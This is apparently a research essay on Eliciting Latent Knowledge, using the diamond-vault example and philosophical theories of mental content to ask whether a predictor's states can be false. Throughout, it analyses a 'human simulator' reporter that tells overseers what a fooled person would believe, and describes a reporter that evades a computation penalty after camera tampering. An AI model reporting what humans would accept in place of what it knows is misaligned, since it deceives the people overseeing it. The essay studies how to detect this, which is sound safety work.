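The human simulator works out which counts each history would show and then what a person would infer from them. All three remaining histories show the same counts. If a person who saw those counts would assign a probability of 0.6 to a glider, the human simulator reports 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. It would give the same answer even if the predictor were almost certain that the cells never move.

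The predictor in this example has the right laws for its world but too little information. The predictor in the fooled case has no term for a replica, which is more like giving the actual history a probability of zero from the start. Scaling up can't change a zero, so after the counts the two glider histories would have probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22, and the translator would report 1.0. That report would be wrong, but it would still translate the predictor's state correctly.

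### Beliefs before and after the outcome

How often a direct translator gives wrong answers in training depends on whether the predictor has seen the outcome yet. In an appendix on generative modeling, Christiano and colleagues treat the predictor as a variational autoencoder, a model that describes a situation with a list of numbers, z. One part takes the footage so far and the planned actions and produces a forecast, which is a probability distribution over z. A second part also receives the footage that followed and produces a revised distribution, the posterior, which represents the model's estimate of what happened. A third part turns z into footage.

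Training pushes up a lower bound on the log probability of the footage that followed:

log p(after | before, action) ≥ E[log p(after | z)] − KL(posterior ‖ forecast)

Here E is an average over values of z drawn from the posterior, and KL measures how far the posterior is from the forecast. The model does well if the posterior explains the footage and the forecast came close to the posterior. (The pseudocode draws z from the forecast in the first term, although the accompanying text names the standard bound, which uses the posterior.)

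Developers train the reporter on values of z from the posterior, which already reflect the outcome. But an owner who wants to vet a plan has to question the reporter before carrying it out, when there is no footage of the outcome and z can only come from the forecast.

Suppose developers run 10,000 plans, and the predictor forecasts a 0.9 chance for each that the diamond will stay in the vault. If the predictor is well calibrated, 1,000 diamonds disappear. The camera then shows an empty pedestal in 990 of these cases, and the thief leaves a replica in the other 10. If the direct translator gave the predictor's best guess from the forecasts, it would answer "yes" every time and be wrong 1,000 times. It instead answers from the posteriors, so it says "no" in the 990 cases where the pedestal is visibly empty and is wrong only about the 10 replicas.

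So training on the posterior removes mistakes that later footage corrects. Other mistakes remain, including the fooled case, either because the footage contains no sign of the truth or because the predictor misreads the sign. These mistakes increase the direct translator's training loss only when the person labelling the scene knows about the replica.

A further complication is that the reporter sees a single draw of z, not the whole distribution. If the posterior gives a 0.97 probability that the diamond is still there, about 3 draws in 100 describe a world where it is gone, and the direct translator answers "no" for those. When the diamond is safe and the labeller is sure of it, these answers count against the translator even though the predictor's best guess is correct.

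Single draws have the advantage of producing definite answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that a rule that penalizes only clearly wrong answers works badly for probabilities. If the diamond stayed in the room, it isn't obvious that a forecast of 10% was clearly worse than one of 90%. A plain "no" about one drawn world is easier to judge, and an owner who wants a probability can draw many worlds and count the answers.

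The basic reporter loss never tests the reporter on a forecast that turned out to be wrong, although one plan in ten in the example has such a forecast. A direct translator needs no extra training to handle these forecasts, provided that a given z means the same thing in a forecast as in a posterior. Other reporters might behave differently on forecasts, and the basic loss wouldn't reveal it. Some of the additional penalties Christiano and colleagues consider use forecasts, but they check only whether the answers seem plausible to a person.

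### Two standards for a good reporter

Christiano and colleagues therefore have two standards. Their success condition forbids answers that the model knows are worse, while their description of the intended reporter requires it to translate the predictor's state. The two standards agree when the predictor is right, so in the tampering case both allow "no" but not "yes". They can differ when the predictor is wrong. In the fooled case, the success condition allows either answer, but a direct translator must answer "yes".

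A reporter can meet the success condition without reliably reporting what the predictor believes. For example, it could answer like a direct translator whenever the predictor is right and flip a coin whenever the predictor is wrong. A reporter trained on true labels that corrects 19 of the predictor's 20 mistakes about replicas would also pass, at least on the strict reading of the criteria.

This may be good enough for the danger that Christiano and colleagues have in mind, which is that the search will choose plans that the predictor itself recognizes as tampering. A predictor that has missed a theft isn't hiding it. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. Under that policy, a "no" when the predictor has been fooled is a welcome warning, even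 though the predictor believes otherwise. But the "no" is still a failure by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which requires honesty.

Translation needs a dictionary, however. Christiano and colleagues could write one for the Game of Life because they had stipulated that each object people recognize corresponds to an exact pattern of cells, but for a trained network someone has to find it. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) returned to this toy world and tried to find one by searching for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output. *ELK Thought Dump* puts the problem of ascribing meaning at the center of ELK.

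Whether the translator reports a mistake depends on this dictionary. Suppose the entry for "glider" covered both gliders and the five cells that never move, because both produce the same counts. The translator would then report 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, and its answer would be true.

Christiano and colleagues would probably reject that entry, judging by their example of people who think miasma, or bad air, causes the flu. In their view, if ten guests at a party catch the flu, an AI that knows about viruses should answer that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern people call miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should not call it miasma, even though the pattern looks the same. By analogy, "diamond" shouldn't cover replicas. But they describe the boundaries as fuzzy, and the example concerns how to apply a human word when the AI understands what happened.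 It doesn't address what the AI's own state means when the AI mistakes the poisoning for the flu.

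## How can a theory of content leave no room for error?

Nobody assigned meanings to the predictor's internal states, so a dictionary for them has to rest on other facts. The obvious candidates are the causes of each state. Smoke means fire because fires cause smoke, and perhaps a state inside the predictor means "diamond" because diamonds cause it. Philosophers have worked on this idea since the 1970s. In its simplest form, it implies that a state is true whenever it occurs, so the predictor in the fooled case has made no mistake.

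### Meaning from causes and from information

Dennis Stampe started the modern discussion with a 1977 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates his point with a photograph of Judy, whose identical twin is Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both sisters, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, agrees that causation explains representation better than resemblance does. If a portrait resembles its sitter, the sitter also resembles the portrait, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. He also requires any theory of this kind to complete the sentence "R represents S if and only if …" without using words like "means" or "true". This requirement suits ELK, because assigning each state the content "whatever the predictor takes to be there" would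 assume what we want to find out.

Fred Dretske developed a version based on information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). His definition, as Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates it, is that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1, while Pr(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading guarantees that there is some. The probability has to come from a lawful connection, so two telephones that happen to ring at the same moment carry no information about each other.

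A signal usually carries many pieces of information at once. For example, any signal that carries the information that a shape is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Dretske therefore identifies content, roughly, with the most specific piece. But information can't be false. Dretske says "false information" is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. So he has to add something to information to explain false belief.

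Requiring a probability of 1 is strict. In Dretske's example, a man sees Jimmy come through the door, but it could have been Jimmy's twin, Johnny. The sight doesn't carry the information that Jimmy is home, no matter how rarely Johnny comes home at that hour. By the same reasoning, if replicas are a real possibility, footage of a diamond never carries the information that the diamond is in the vault, even when it is.

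Dretske softens this by holding some conditions fixed. A voltmeter's spring could start behaving like putty, but we ignore that possibility when we read the needle. He admits that what we choose to ignore is partly pragmatic. Whether replicas are as far-fetched as the putty depends on who might rob the vault, and the predictor's state doesn't determine that.

### From causes to a state that is always true

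Fodor begins with a short argument. For some state N in the predictor, it goes like this:

1. N's truth condition is whatever caused it.
2. Only something that actually happened can cause N, so the truth condition holds.
3. A state is true if its truth condition holds, so N is true.

Fodor doesn't claim that this is decisive. A natural reply is that the argument is about single occasions, but content could belong to the type of state and be determined by what usually causes that type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. Dogs usually cause this type of state, so it means "dog", and it is false this time because a fox caused it. Fodor calls such occurrences "wild".

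The reply works only if there is a reason to count the dogs and exclude the foxes. Suppose a replica causes N when there is no diamond. Then replicas, like diamonds, are enough to cause N in at least some conditions. N also correlates better with "diamond or replica" than with either one alone, because that description covers the occasions when either one causes N. If the best correlation determines content, N means "diamond or replica" and is true when a replica causes it. This is called the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement in logic.

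The same steps apply to every further cause. If C₁, …, Cₙ are all the things that can cause N, then N means "C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ". Whenever N occurs, at least one of these has happened, which makes the whole statement true. N could misrepresent only by occurring without any of its causes, which is impossible.

Keeping replicas out of the training scenes doesn't help, because merely possible causes count too. Fodor cites Dretske's own view of a planet that has two watery liquids, H₂O and another substance, XYZ. Someone there learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ but would have responded to H₂O in the same way. On Dretske's view, when this person believes something is water, they believe it is either H₂O or XYZ. Likewise, a predictor that had seen only real diamonds would have a state meaning "diamond or replica" if a replica would also have triggered that state.

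In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor called the unrestricted idea the Crude Causal Theory. Roche and Sober quote his formulation in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, under which a symbol expresses a property if, by natural law, "all and only instances of the property cause tokenings of the symbol". The "only" fails because replicas can also cause tokenings. *Covariance II* points out that the "all" fails too, since some cats never cause anyone to think of a cat. Similarly, a diamond under a cloth would have no effect on N.

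Philosophers disagree about whether Stampe and Dretske held such a crude theory. Stampe appealed to normal conditions and Dretske to a period of learning. Fodor argues that neither restriction works, but Roche and Sober think that both men anticipated the problem and that their theories avoid it. The derivation above is secure only against a theory with no such restriction.

Representing a diamond because of something other than a diamond isn't always a mistake. If someone asks what kind of animal Fido is, the question may make you think of a dog when none is present, but you haven't made an error. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* warn against equating the disjunction problem with the possibility of false belief. The vault's predictor may often be in a similar position, because it has to represent a diamond whenever it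 works out that a proposed plan would lead to one. A theory of content has to exclude the proposal from what the state means, even though the proposal causes no error.

### A thousand occasions

Suppose engineers log 1,000 occasions on which N occurs, and later establish what was in front of the camera each time. They find a diamond on 970 occasions, a replica on 25, and on the other 5 an image of a diamond that someone had projected above an empty pedestal. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.)

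| If N means | Times true | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" | 970 | 30 |
| "Diamond or projected image" | 975 | 25 |
| "Diamond or replica" | 995 | 5 |
| "Diamond, replica or projected image" | 1,000 | 0 |

The log is compatible with every row. To count the 25 replicas as mistakes, the engineers must already have decided that N means "diamond", which they cannot determine from the log. They could also choose a narrower reading, such as "diamond in daylight", which would give 400 errors if 600 of the diamonds appeared in daylight.

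The engineers might prefer the reading on which the predictor makes the fewest errors. Fodor thinks causal theories have a "principle of charity" like this built in. Engineers who follow this rule would choose the last row, and if a hologram set off N next time, they would add holograms to the list. They would never find the predictor mistaken about anything.

A less strict theory would require only a high correlation. Under this theory, N means the most specific claim built from the three causes that has a probability of at least t when N occurs.

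| Threshold t | N means | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | "Diamond" | 30 |
| 0.99 | "Diamond or replica" | 5 |
| 1 | "Diamond, replica or projected image" | 0 |

Now N can be false, as long as t is below 1. But raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 turns 25 mistakes into correct judgements, even though the predictor and the vault are the same in all three rows.

An increase in theft can have the same effect even if the threshold stays at 0.95. Suppose the next 1,000 occurrences of N involve 900 diamonds, 95 replicas and 5 projected images. "Diamond" now has a probability of 0.90 and no longer qualifies, while "diamond or replica" still has 0.995. The number of errors therefore falls from 30 to 5, although replicas cause N almost four times as often as before.

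One of Dretske's reasons for refusing to go below 1 is that any lower threshold is arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that the ball you drew is red, and it is hard to say how many more red balls would be enough. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, likewise object that a threshold of 0.95 could just as well be 0.949.

Another of Dretske's reasons is that he finds it unacceptable for a signal to carry two pieces of information but not their combination. The log shows how this could happen. With a threshold of 0.972, N carries the messages "diamond or replica" (0.995) and "diamond or projected image" (0.975). Both can be true only if there is a diamond. But "diamond" has a probability of 0.97, so N doesn't carry that message.

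He also wanted information to survive copying. If N carries information about the footage, and the footage carries information about the pedestal, then N should carry that information about the pedestal too. With a threshold of 0.95 and two links that each hold with probability 0.97, the probability over the whole chain can drop to about 0.94, so N would not carry the information about the pedestal even though each link meets the threshold.

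Suppes, in *Probability and information*, calls the strict requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a much weaker condition, that a belief and its content are positively correlated. They say this condition obviously allows misrepresentation, and they are right, since a positive correlation can have plenty of exceptions.

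A positive correlation alone, though, doesn't determine N's content. Suppose the log comes from 2,000 scenes, of which 1,000 contain the diamond and 25 a replica. When N occurs, the probability of a diamond rises from 0.5 to 0.97, and that of a replica from 0.0125 to 0.025. N is positively correlated with both, even though it would be wrong 975 times if it meant "replica".

### When N does not occur

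The engineers' log covers only the occasions on which N occurred. Roche and Sober show that records of its absence can help to decide between readings. Here are two vaults that would both produce the 970 diamonds and 25 replicas in the log:

| | Diamond scenes in which N occurs | Replica scenes in which N occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Vault A | 970 of 1,000 | 25 of 500 |
| Vault B | 970 of 1,000 | 25 of 25 |

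Roche and Sober turn each reading into a hypothesis about what causes the state, and score the hypotheses with the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard statistical tool:

score = log Pr(data | fitted hypothesis) − number of adjustable parameters

The score subtracts a penalty for adjustable parameters because a hypothesis with many of them can fit chance patterns in old data and then predict new data badly. "Only diamonds make N more likely" and "diamonds and replicas make N equally more likely" each have one adjustable parameter, so whichever fits the data better gets the higher score.

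In vault A, a diamond sets off N 97% of the time and a replica only 5% of the time. The "diamond" hypothesis wins, and the 25 replicas count as errors. In vault B, a replica sets off N at least as reliably as a diamond does, so "diamond or replica" wins and the replicas count as correct.

Roche and Sober offer the method as a way to estimate which hypothesis will predict best, not as an account of what content is. They also don't claim that their principle linking meanings to causes is adequate. Still, if this were the only evidence of what the state means, a clumsy replica that occasionally got past the predictor would show that the predictor makes mistakes. But a replica that got past it every time, like the one in the fooled case, would become part of what the state means.

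### A mistaken belief or a coarse concept

"Diamond or replica" is a strange belief to attribute to the predictor if it has never represented replicas. Roche and Sober notice the same problem with a much-discussed example, a frog that snaps at both flies and small pellets. Believing "that's a fly or a pellet" seems to require a concept of each, and this frog can't tell them apart. Roche and Sober suggest "small dark object" as another candidate for what the frog believes, which covers both without an "or".

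For the vault, the equivalent is "diamond-looking thing". A predictor might have the concept of a diamond, apply it to the replica and be wrong. Or it might never have distinguished diamonds from things that look like them, in which case it applies its coarser concept to the replica and is right. The disjunctive reading treats these two predictors alike, because it makes N true of a replica in both. It describes the coarse predictor tolerably well, but it removes the other one's mistake. (A predictor that has both concepts and can't decide between them is different again, because it would divide its probability between "diamond" and "replica".)

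Roche and Sober compare two imaginary frogs that differ in much this way. A cautious frog sorts what it sees into "fly or pellet" and "neither". It never has a false belief, but it eats every pellet. A bolder frog has separate beliefs for flies and pellets and sometimes mixes them up. It eats only what it takes for a fly, and it does better than the cautious frog when

c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

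The left side is the harm it avoids by recognizing pellets, where c is the harm from eating one, s₂ is the probability that one is present, and e₂ is the chance of mistaking it for a fly. The right side is the benefit it loses by mistaking flies for pellets, where b is the benefit of eating a fly, s₁ is the probability that one is present, and e₁ is the chance of mistaking it for a pellet.

In one of their examples, c is 80, b is 2, s₂ is 5/8 and s₁ is 1/8. Even if the bolder frog is wrong half the time about both, the left side is 25 and the right side is 0.125. So an animal can benefit from a finer concept that it often misapplies. But it benefits only because pellets do harm. If c were 0, the bolder frog could never do better than the cautious one.

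In training, a perfect replica is like a harmless pellet. Suppose the predictor gives probability p to a diamond and r to a replica, and either one would produce the coming image with probability q. Leaving aside the other possibilities, the probability of the image is

p × q + r × q = (p + r) × q

The loss depends on p and r only through their sum. A predictor with p = 0.97 and r = 0 gets the same loss as one with p = 0 and r = 0.97, or one with a single node for "diamond-looking thing" at 0.97. If this holds for every training scene, nothing in the loss makes gradient descent favor one of these predictors over the others.

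The same difficulty comes up in discussions of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical rabbits with neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make them freeze. The rabbits survive more often, but either their sensitivity to dogs or their sensitivity to things that look like dogs could explain this. One response is that only dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain the survival. There is no parallel response for the predictor if its loss comes only from images, because the loss doesn't include how much worse off the owner is with a replica than with a diamond.

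The argument depends on q being the same for diamonds and replicas, but in some scenes q would differ. Suppose a plan drags the stone across a glass plate and then sets it on a spring scale in view of the camera. A diamond scratches the glass and pushes the scale down to a certain mark, while a replica does neither. If the predictor has the concept of a diamond and knows how diamonds behave, it expects the scratch and the reading to go together. When no scratch appears, it should become less confident that the scale will reach that mark, perhaps because it suspects a doctored camera.

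A predictor with only the coarse concept may have learned that diamond-looking things usually scratch glass and usually weigh a certain amount. If it has nothing to connect the two facts, a missing scratch wouldn't change its prediction of the scale's reading. Footage of replicas going through both tests would give the two predictors different losses. Vault footage might never show this, in which case training wouldn't favour either concept.

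### Pixels, surface or stone

When a real diamond is on the pedestal, light reflects off its surface into the camera, the pixels take on certain values, and N occurs. The diamond, its surface and the pixels all cause N, so a causal theory also has to determine which of them N is about. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of a representation that might be about a snake or a snake-shaped impression on the retina.

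Roche and Sober call this the distality problem and distinguish it from the disjunction problem, which involves alternatives, such as a diamond or a replica that could be in the same place at the same time. The stone, the surface and the pixels are stages of one process, and all of them are present even when there is no deception.

The two problems are easy to confuse because they can produce the same error counts. Suppose the pixels showed a diamond on all 1,000 logged occasions. If N is about the pixels, it is never wrong. If it is about a surface on the pedestal that looks like a diamond's, it is wrong 5 times, once for each projected image. If it is about the stone, it is wrong 30 times. Reading N as "diamond, replica or projected image", "diamond or replica" or "diamond" gives the same three totals. But the full disjunction is still about what is in front of the camera, whereas a state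 about pixels isn't about the contents of the vault.

Solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. If we settle that N is about the stone on the pedestal, it might still mean "diamond or replica". If we instead ban "or" from contents, N could still be about a single pattern of pixels, because that content satisfies the ban.

In practice many patterns would set off N, and Dretske hoped to use this. The frog's state can indicate a fly without indicating which of several retinal states the fly has produced, which seems to favour the fly as the state's content. But the state also indicates that one of those retinal states is occurring, so its content could still be a disjunction of them. Roche and Sober note that Dretske saw this problem and needed a further condition to deal with it.

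In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober test eight basic theories that determine content from causes and probabilities alone, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none can handle both.

A rule that picks the claim with the highest probability given N will always rank a wider disjunction higher. The reverse rule picks the condition that makes N most probable. In Vault A, diamonds set off N 97% of the time, while diamonds and replicas together do so in 995 of 1,500 scenes, or about 66%. The reverse rule therefore selects "diamond" over "diamond or replica", which leaves room for error. But diamonds set off N only by way of the pixels, and the right pixels might do so 99% of the time. In that case, the same rule makes N about pixels.

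Roche and Sober found one theory that passes both tests. They don't recommend it, because it compares squared probabilities for no obvious reason and fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction test.

A theory can therefore allow a state to be false and still not allow the error that matters in the vault. If N is about pixels, it would be false if an electrical fault set it off without the right pixels, but it would be true when the replica produced those pixels.

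## Without error, which reporters can still be told apart?

Two reporters that give different answers are different under any theory of content. In the tampering case, for example, the direct translator still outputs "no" and the human simulator still outputs "yes". But one of them counts as a translator only if there is a fact about what the predictor's state means. A theory on which the state is never false removes some of these facts, and identifying which ones requires an exact definition of translation.

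### A definition of translation

Friedl and colleagues don't need such a definition, because their questions name the predictor's variables. For a trained network, the definition has to mention both a vehicle and a content assignment.

Let s be the predictor's internal state and v(s) the part of it that serves as the vehicle. The content assignment C gives each vehicle a set of possible situations, the ones in which what it represents is true. R(s, q) is the reporter's answer to question q. The reporter R is a direct translator relative to v and C if it meets two conditions:

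- If C(v(s)) = C(v(s′)), then R(s, q) = R(s′, q) for every question q.
- If q has the same answer in every situation in C(v(s)), then R(s, q) is that answer.

The first condition makes the answers depend only on content. It isn't enough by itself, because a reporter that answers "yes" to every question meets it. The second condition applies when the content determines the answer to a question. If a node means "diamond in vault", the diamond is in the vault in every situation in the node's set, so the content determines whether the diamond is there. It doesn't determine whether the guard is awake, because he is awake in some of those situations and asleep in others.

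For simplicity, a node counts as "on" when the predictor's best guess is "yes", so the 0.97 in the fooled case turns the diamond node on. If that node means "diamond in vault", a translator has to output "yes". The actual situation, with a replica on the pedestal, isn't in the set, which is how this notation expresses misrepresentation.

### The translator can no longer contradict the facts

Suppose instead that the content of the diamond node is the disjunction of all the situations that can switch it on. Whenever the node is on, the actual situation is then one of these. If they all contain a diamond, the translator answers "yes", and a truth reporter agrees because the actual situation contains one too. If none of them does, both answer "no". This rules out the four of the eight combinations of truth, belief and human judgment in which the predictor is wrong.

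The truth reporter still answers more questions. On the engineers' 1,000 logged occasions, it would say "yes" 970 times and "no" 30 times. The content "diamond, replica or projected image" would not answer the question on any of them. But no reporter that reads only the diamond node could match the truth reporter, because the node is active every time.

A fairer comparison is with a cautious reporter that reads the node, answers only when it can't be wrong, and otherwise says "can't tell". It says "yes" only if every situation that could have switched the node on contains a diamond. Under the disjunctive theory, this is also the test for whether the node's content settles the question. So the cautious reporter always gives the same answers as a translator that says "can't tell" when the content doesn't settle the question. Translating the state then means reporting what it guarantees, which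 is close to Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1.

This makes the translator less useful for finding faults, because "can't tell" doesn't show that the predictor was confident the diamond was safe. The owner might get the same answer with a predictor that gave equal probability to a diamond and a replica, and that predictor would need a different repair.

### Opposite answers can both be translations

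An owner who has to accept or reject a plan may insist on a "yes" or "no" answer. Suppose that whenever the diamond node is on, one reporter says "yes" and another says "no". Neither answer contradicts the node's content, "diamond, replica or projected image", so both reporters are direct translators by the definition, despite giving opposite answers.

Christiano and colleagues need a reporter that can distinguish the expected causal history behind a reassuring picture from the alternatives. The data may not come from the camera at all, the camera's photodetectors may have failed, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture of the thing it is supposed to film. The disjunctive content includes both the expected history and these alternatives, so a faithful translation of it doesn't tell the owner which one occurred.

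Training would still favor one of the two reporters. If the labels are correct, the reporter that says "yes" makes 30 errors in 1,000 and the one that says "no" makes 970. But which reporter training favors depends on how often thieves leave replicas. If replicas caused 600 of the next 1,000 occurrences, training on correct labels would favor the reporter that says "no", even though the content was the same.

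If the diamond node means "diamond in vault" and the stone has a dull glint, the direct translator reports the predictor's belief by answering "yes", but the reporter trained on true labels contradicts that belief by answering "no".

Now suppose the vehicle is the node and the glint together, and its contents are disjunctive. With a bright glint, the content is "bright diamond or bright replica", and with a dull one it is "dull diamond or dull replica". Neither content settles the question, so a translator can give any combination of answers, and both reporters are translators. The definition therefore no longer identifies which of them reports the predictor's opinion. With ten different contents that didn't settle the question, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of "yes" and "no" would count as translation.

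The owner could ask a question that the content does settle, such as "Is there a diamond, a replica or a projected image on the pedestal?" All faithful translators would correctly say "yes", but she still wouldn't know that the predictor had overlooked the possibility of a replica.

### Is the human simulator a translator too?

The human simulator answers "yes" when the forecast footage would convince a person that the diamond is there. This happens when the diamond is visibly there or the deception is good enough. If "yes" means only that one of these conditions holds, the human simulator is never wrong, so it might be considered just another translator.

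But the predictor has more than one internal state that a reporter could translate:

| Case | Diamond node | Tampering node | Predicted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | On | Off | Diamond |
| Fooled case | On | Off | Diamond |
| Tampering case | Off | On | Diamond |

The human simulator ignores the two nodes. In the tampering case, it answers "no" when asked whether anyone touched the camera. If the tampering node means "someone tampered with the camera", that answer contradicts the node.

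Making the node's content disjunctive doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose a harmless voltage spike in the camera's cable can also switch the tampering node on. Its content is then "tampering or a voltage spike", which leaves open whether anyone tampered. But the owner can ask whether there was either tampering or a spike. A reporter that goes by the node's content answers "yes", while the human simulator answers "no", since a person watching would have noticed nothing. The two reporters can still be told apart because undisturbed scenes don't switch the node on, so it still carries information that the image lacks.

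The contradiction disappears if we can ignore the tampering node and use the predicted image as the vehicle. The image can come from a real diamond, a replica, a projection or a doctored camera. If its content is only that at least one of these sources is present, that content doesn't determine whether the diamond is there or whether anyone tampered.

The next table compares each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" with the content of each vehicle. The direct translator still answers "yes" and then "no", the human simulator answers "yes" both times, and the truth reporter answers "no" both times. The table assumes that the diamond node switches off only when there is no diamond.

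| Vehicle | What it means when it indicates a diamond | Case | Answer settled by the content | Direct translator | Human simulator | Truth reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond node | "Diamond" | Fooled | Yes | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| Diamond node | "Diamond" | Tampering | No | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |
| Diamond node | "Diamond, replica or projected image" | Fooled | None | Fits | Fits | Fits |
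| Diamond node | "Diamond, replica or projected image" | Tampering | No | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |
| Predicted image | "Diamond" | Fooled | Yes | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| Predicted image | "Diamond" | Tampering | Yes | Contradicts | Fits | Contradicts |
| Predicted image | "Diamond, replica, projected image or doctored camera" | Fooled | None | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Predicted image | "Diamond, replica, projected image or doctored camera" | Tampering | None | Fits | Fits | Fits |

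Making the content disjunctive without changing the vehicle removes the conflict in the fooled case but not in the tampering case. Changing only the vehicle reverses the result in the tampering case, because if the image simply means "diamond", the predictor is mistaken there and the human simulator reports its mistaken belief. With both changes, no answer contradicts the content.

The first condition of the definition still matters in the last two rows. Relative to the image, the human simulator meets it but the direct translator doesn't, because the direct translator's answer changes between an ordinary scene and the tampering case while the image stays the same. But if we can choose a different vehicle for each reporter, both are translators, and the word no longer distinguishes them.

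If false alarms can switch the diamond node off, "off" means only that the diamond is missing or there was a false alarm, so this state also leaves open whether the diamond is there. To tell the reporters apart, one then has to ask whether either of the two is true, as with the voltage spike.

All of this assumes that human words keep their ordinary meanings. If the disjunctive theory also applied to people, "diamond" in the owner's mind might mean "diamond or convincing picture of one", since both cause her to think of a diamond. The human simulator's "yes" would then be a true answer to her question even in the tampering case, and nobody would have deceived her. Christiano and colleagues rule this out for ordinary words. They say that if someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, it is plainly wrong to report that the same chair has been there all along. But anyone who accepts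 disjunctive content for the predictor has to explain why the owner's concepts work differently.

### Choosing the right vehicle

There are reasons to distrust the predicted image as a representation of the diamond. In a weather example from Friedl and colleagues, a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A capable system that learns of the fault stops relying on the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. The reading and the wind are separately named variables, so a question about the wind can't be a question about the reading. In the vault, the predicted image is like the reading, but a trained network has no labels showing which of its parts stands for the diamond.

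Christiano and colleagues consider using the order of computation instead. The predicted image comes last, so they find it suspicious if a reporter depends on it. Their proposal lets a reporter choose which of the predictor's activations it reads, and penalizes it for the computation needed to produce them. (A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, stops it from reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work.)

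Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes it, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera.

But Christiano and colleagues also found a way around this penalty. A robber might first doctor the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has doctored the camera, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already work out that nobody will believe it is gone. A bad reporter could follow a disjunctive rule, answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or a person will believe it is. It doesn't need the predicted image to do this.

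At that early stage, the reporter's "yes" doesn't contradict the tampering node, because tampering leaves open whether a theft will follow. The contradiction appears only when the predictor infers the theft and the diamond node switches off. So a translator's answers have to be consistent with everything the predictor eventually concludes, including what it concludes after the reporter could have stopped reading.

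### Representations that are not beliefs

A stricter definition might require a reporter to be faithful to every vehicle at once, but a predictor may represent things it doesn't believe. To forecast a robbery, it might track what the guard and the thief each think, and what another AI with the same sensors would conclude. In the tampering case, its record of the guard's view represents the diamond as safe, while the predictor itself believes the diamond is gone.

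The guard's record could have the content "diamond in vault" without any disjunction. A reporter that translated this record would get its content right but still be wrong about what the predictor believes. The guard is usually right in easy scenes, so a reporter trained on those scenes could learn to read the guard's record instead of the predictor's own beliefs.

A predictor might also consist of several smaller models whose votes determine its overall view. Suppose there are three, each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. Any one of them disagrees with the majority when it is right and the other two are wrong, or when it is wrong and the other two are right:

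0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09

A reporter that reads only one of the three would therefore misreport the predictor's view 9% of the time. If all three agree in every training scene, these errors won't show up in training. Similarly, someone who predicts Senate votes by always asking the same well-connected senator may do well until the coalitions change.

Disjunctive content makes such mistakes harder to find. With ordinary content, "the diamond is in the vault" contradicts "the diamond is gone", so developers who find both in the predictor know that it can't straightforwardly believe both. On the disjunctive reading, the guard's record means "the diamond is in the vault or something has deceived the guard", which is compatible with the diamond being gone. Both records are true, so developers have no contradiction to notice.

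Researchers could still look at how the predictor uses each record. Its record of the guard's view should affect its forecasts of what the guard will do, while its own view of the diamond should affect its forecasts of what a scale will read if someone weighs the stone. This difference in use remains even if the disjunctive theory is true, though further argument is needed to establish which uses make a representation a belief.

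### Filling in the gaps

A reporter also has to infer some beliefs that the predictor doesn't store explicitly. For example, if the predictor represents the diamond as lying undisturbed from 11:00 to 13:00, a reporter may reasonably report that the predictor believes it was there at noon, even if the predictor stores no separate record for noon.

A reporter might read a few parts of the predictor's state that are easy to decipher and guess the rest from what usually happens. The guesses may be right throughout training, but they aren't translations of anything in the predictor.

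The formal definition doesn't fully separate good inferences from bad ones. It treats a content as a set of situations, so a content includes every logical consequence of what the predictor represents. Suppose the predictor represents the code to a safe as the smaller prime factor of 3,127. The code is 53 in every situation that fits this description, since 3,127 = 53 × 59. The definition therefore requires a translator to answer "53", even if the predictor has never factored the number and has no advantage in opening the safe. An acceptable definition would have to limit how much reasoning the reporter may do beyond the predictor's own.

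A disjunctive theory creates the reverse problem. If the content is "diamond, replica or projected image", it doesn't determine whether there is a diamond, so a reporter that must say "yes" or "no" has to go beyond the content. Either answer is then creative interpretation, even the "yes" that seemed to be a simple translation.

### Cheap truth

Taken to the extreme, creative interpretation makes any reporter a translator, as long as its answers about each state are consistent with one another. We can treat the whole state as the vehicle and define its content as the set of situations in which all of the reporter's answers about that state are true. The reporter then meets both conditions of the definition. The human simulator, for example, is a translator relative to a content assignment based on what people would say.

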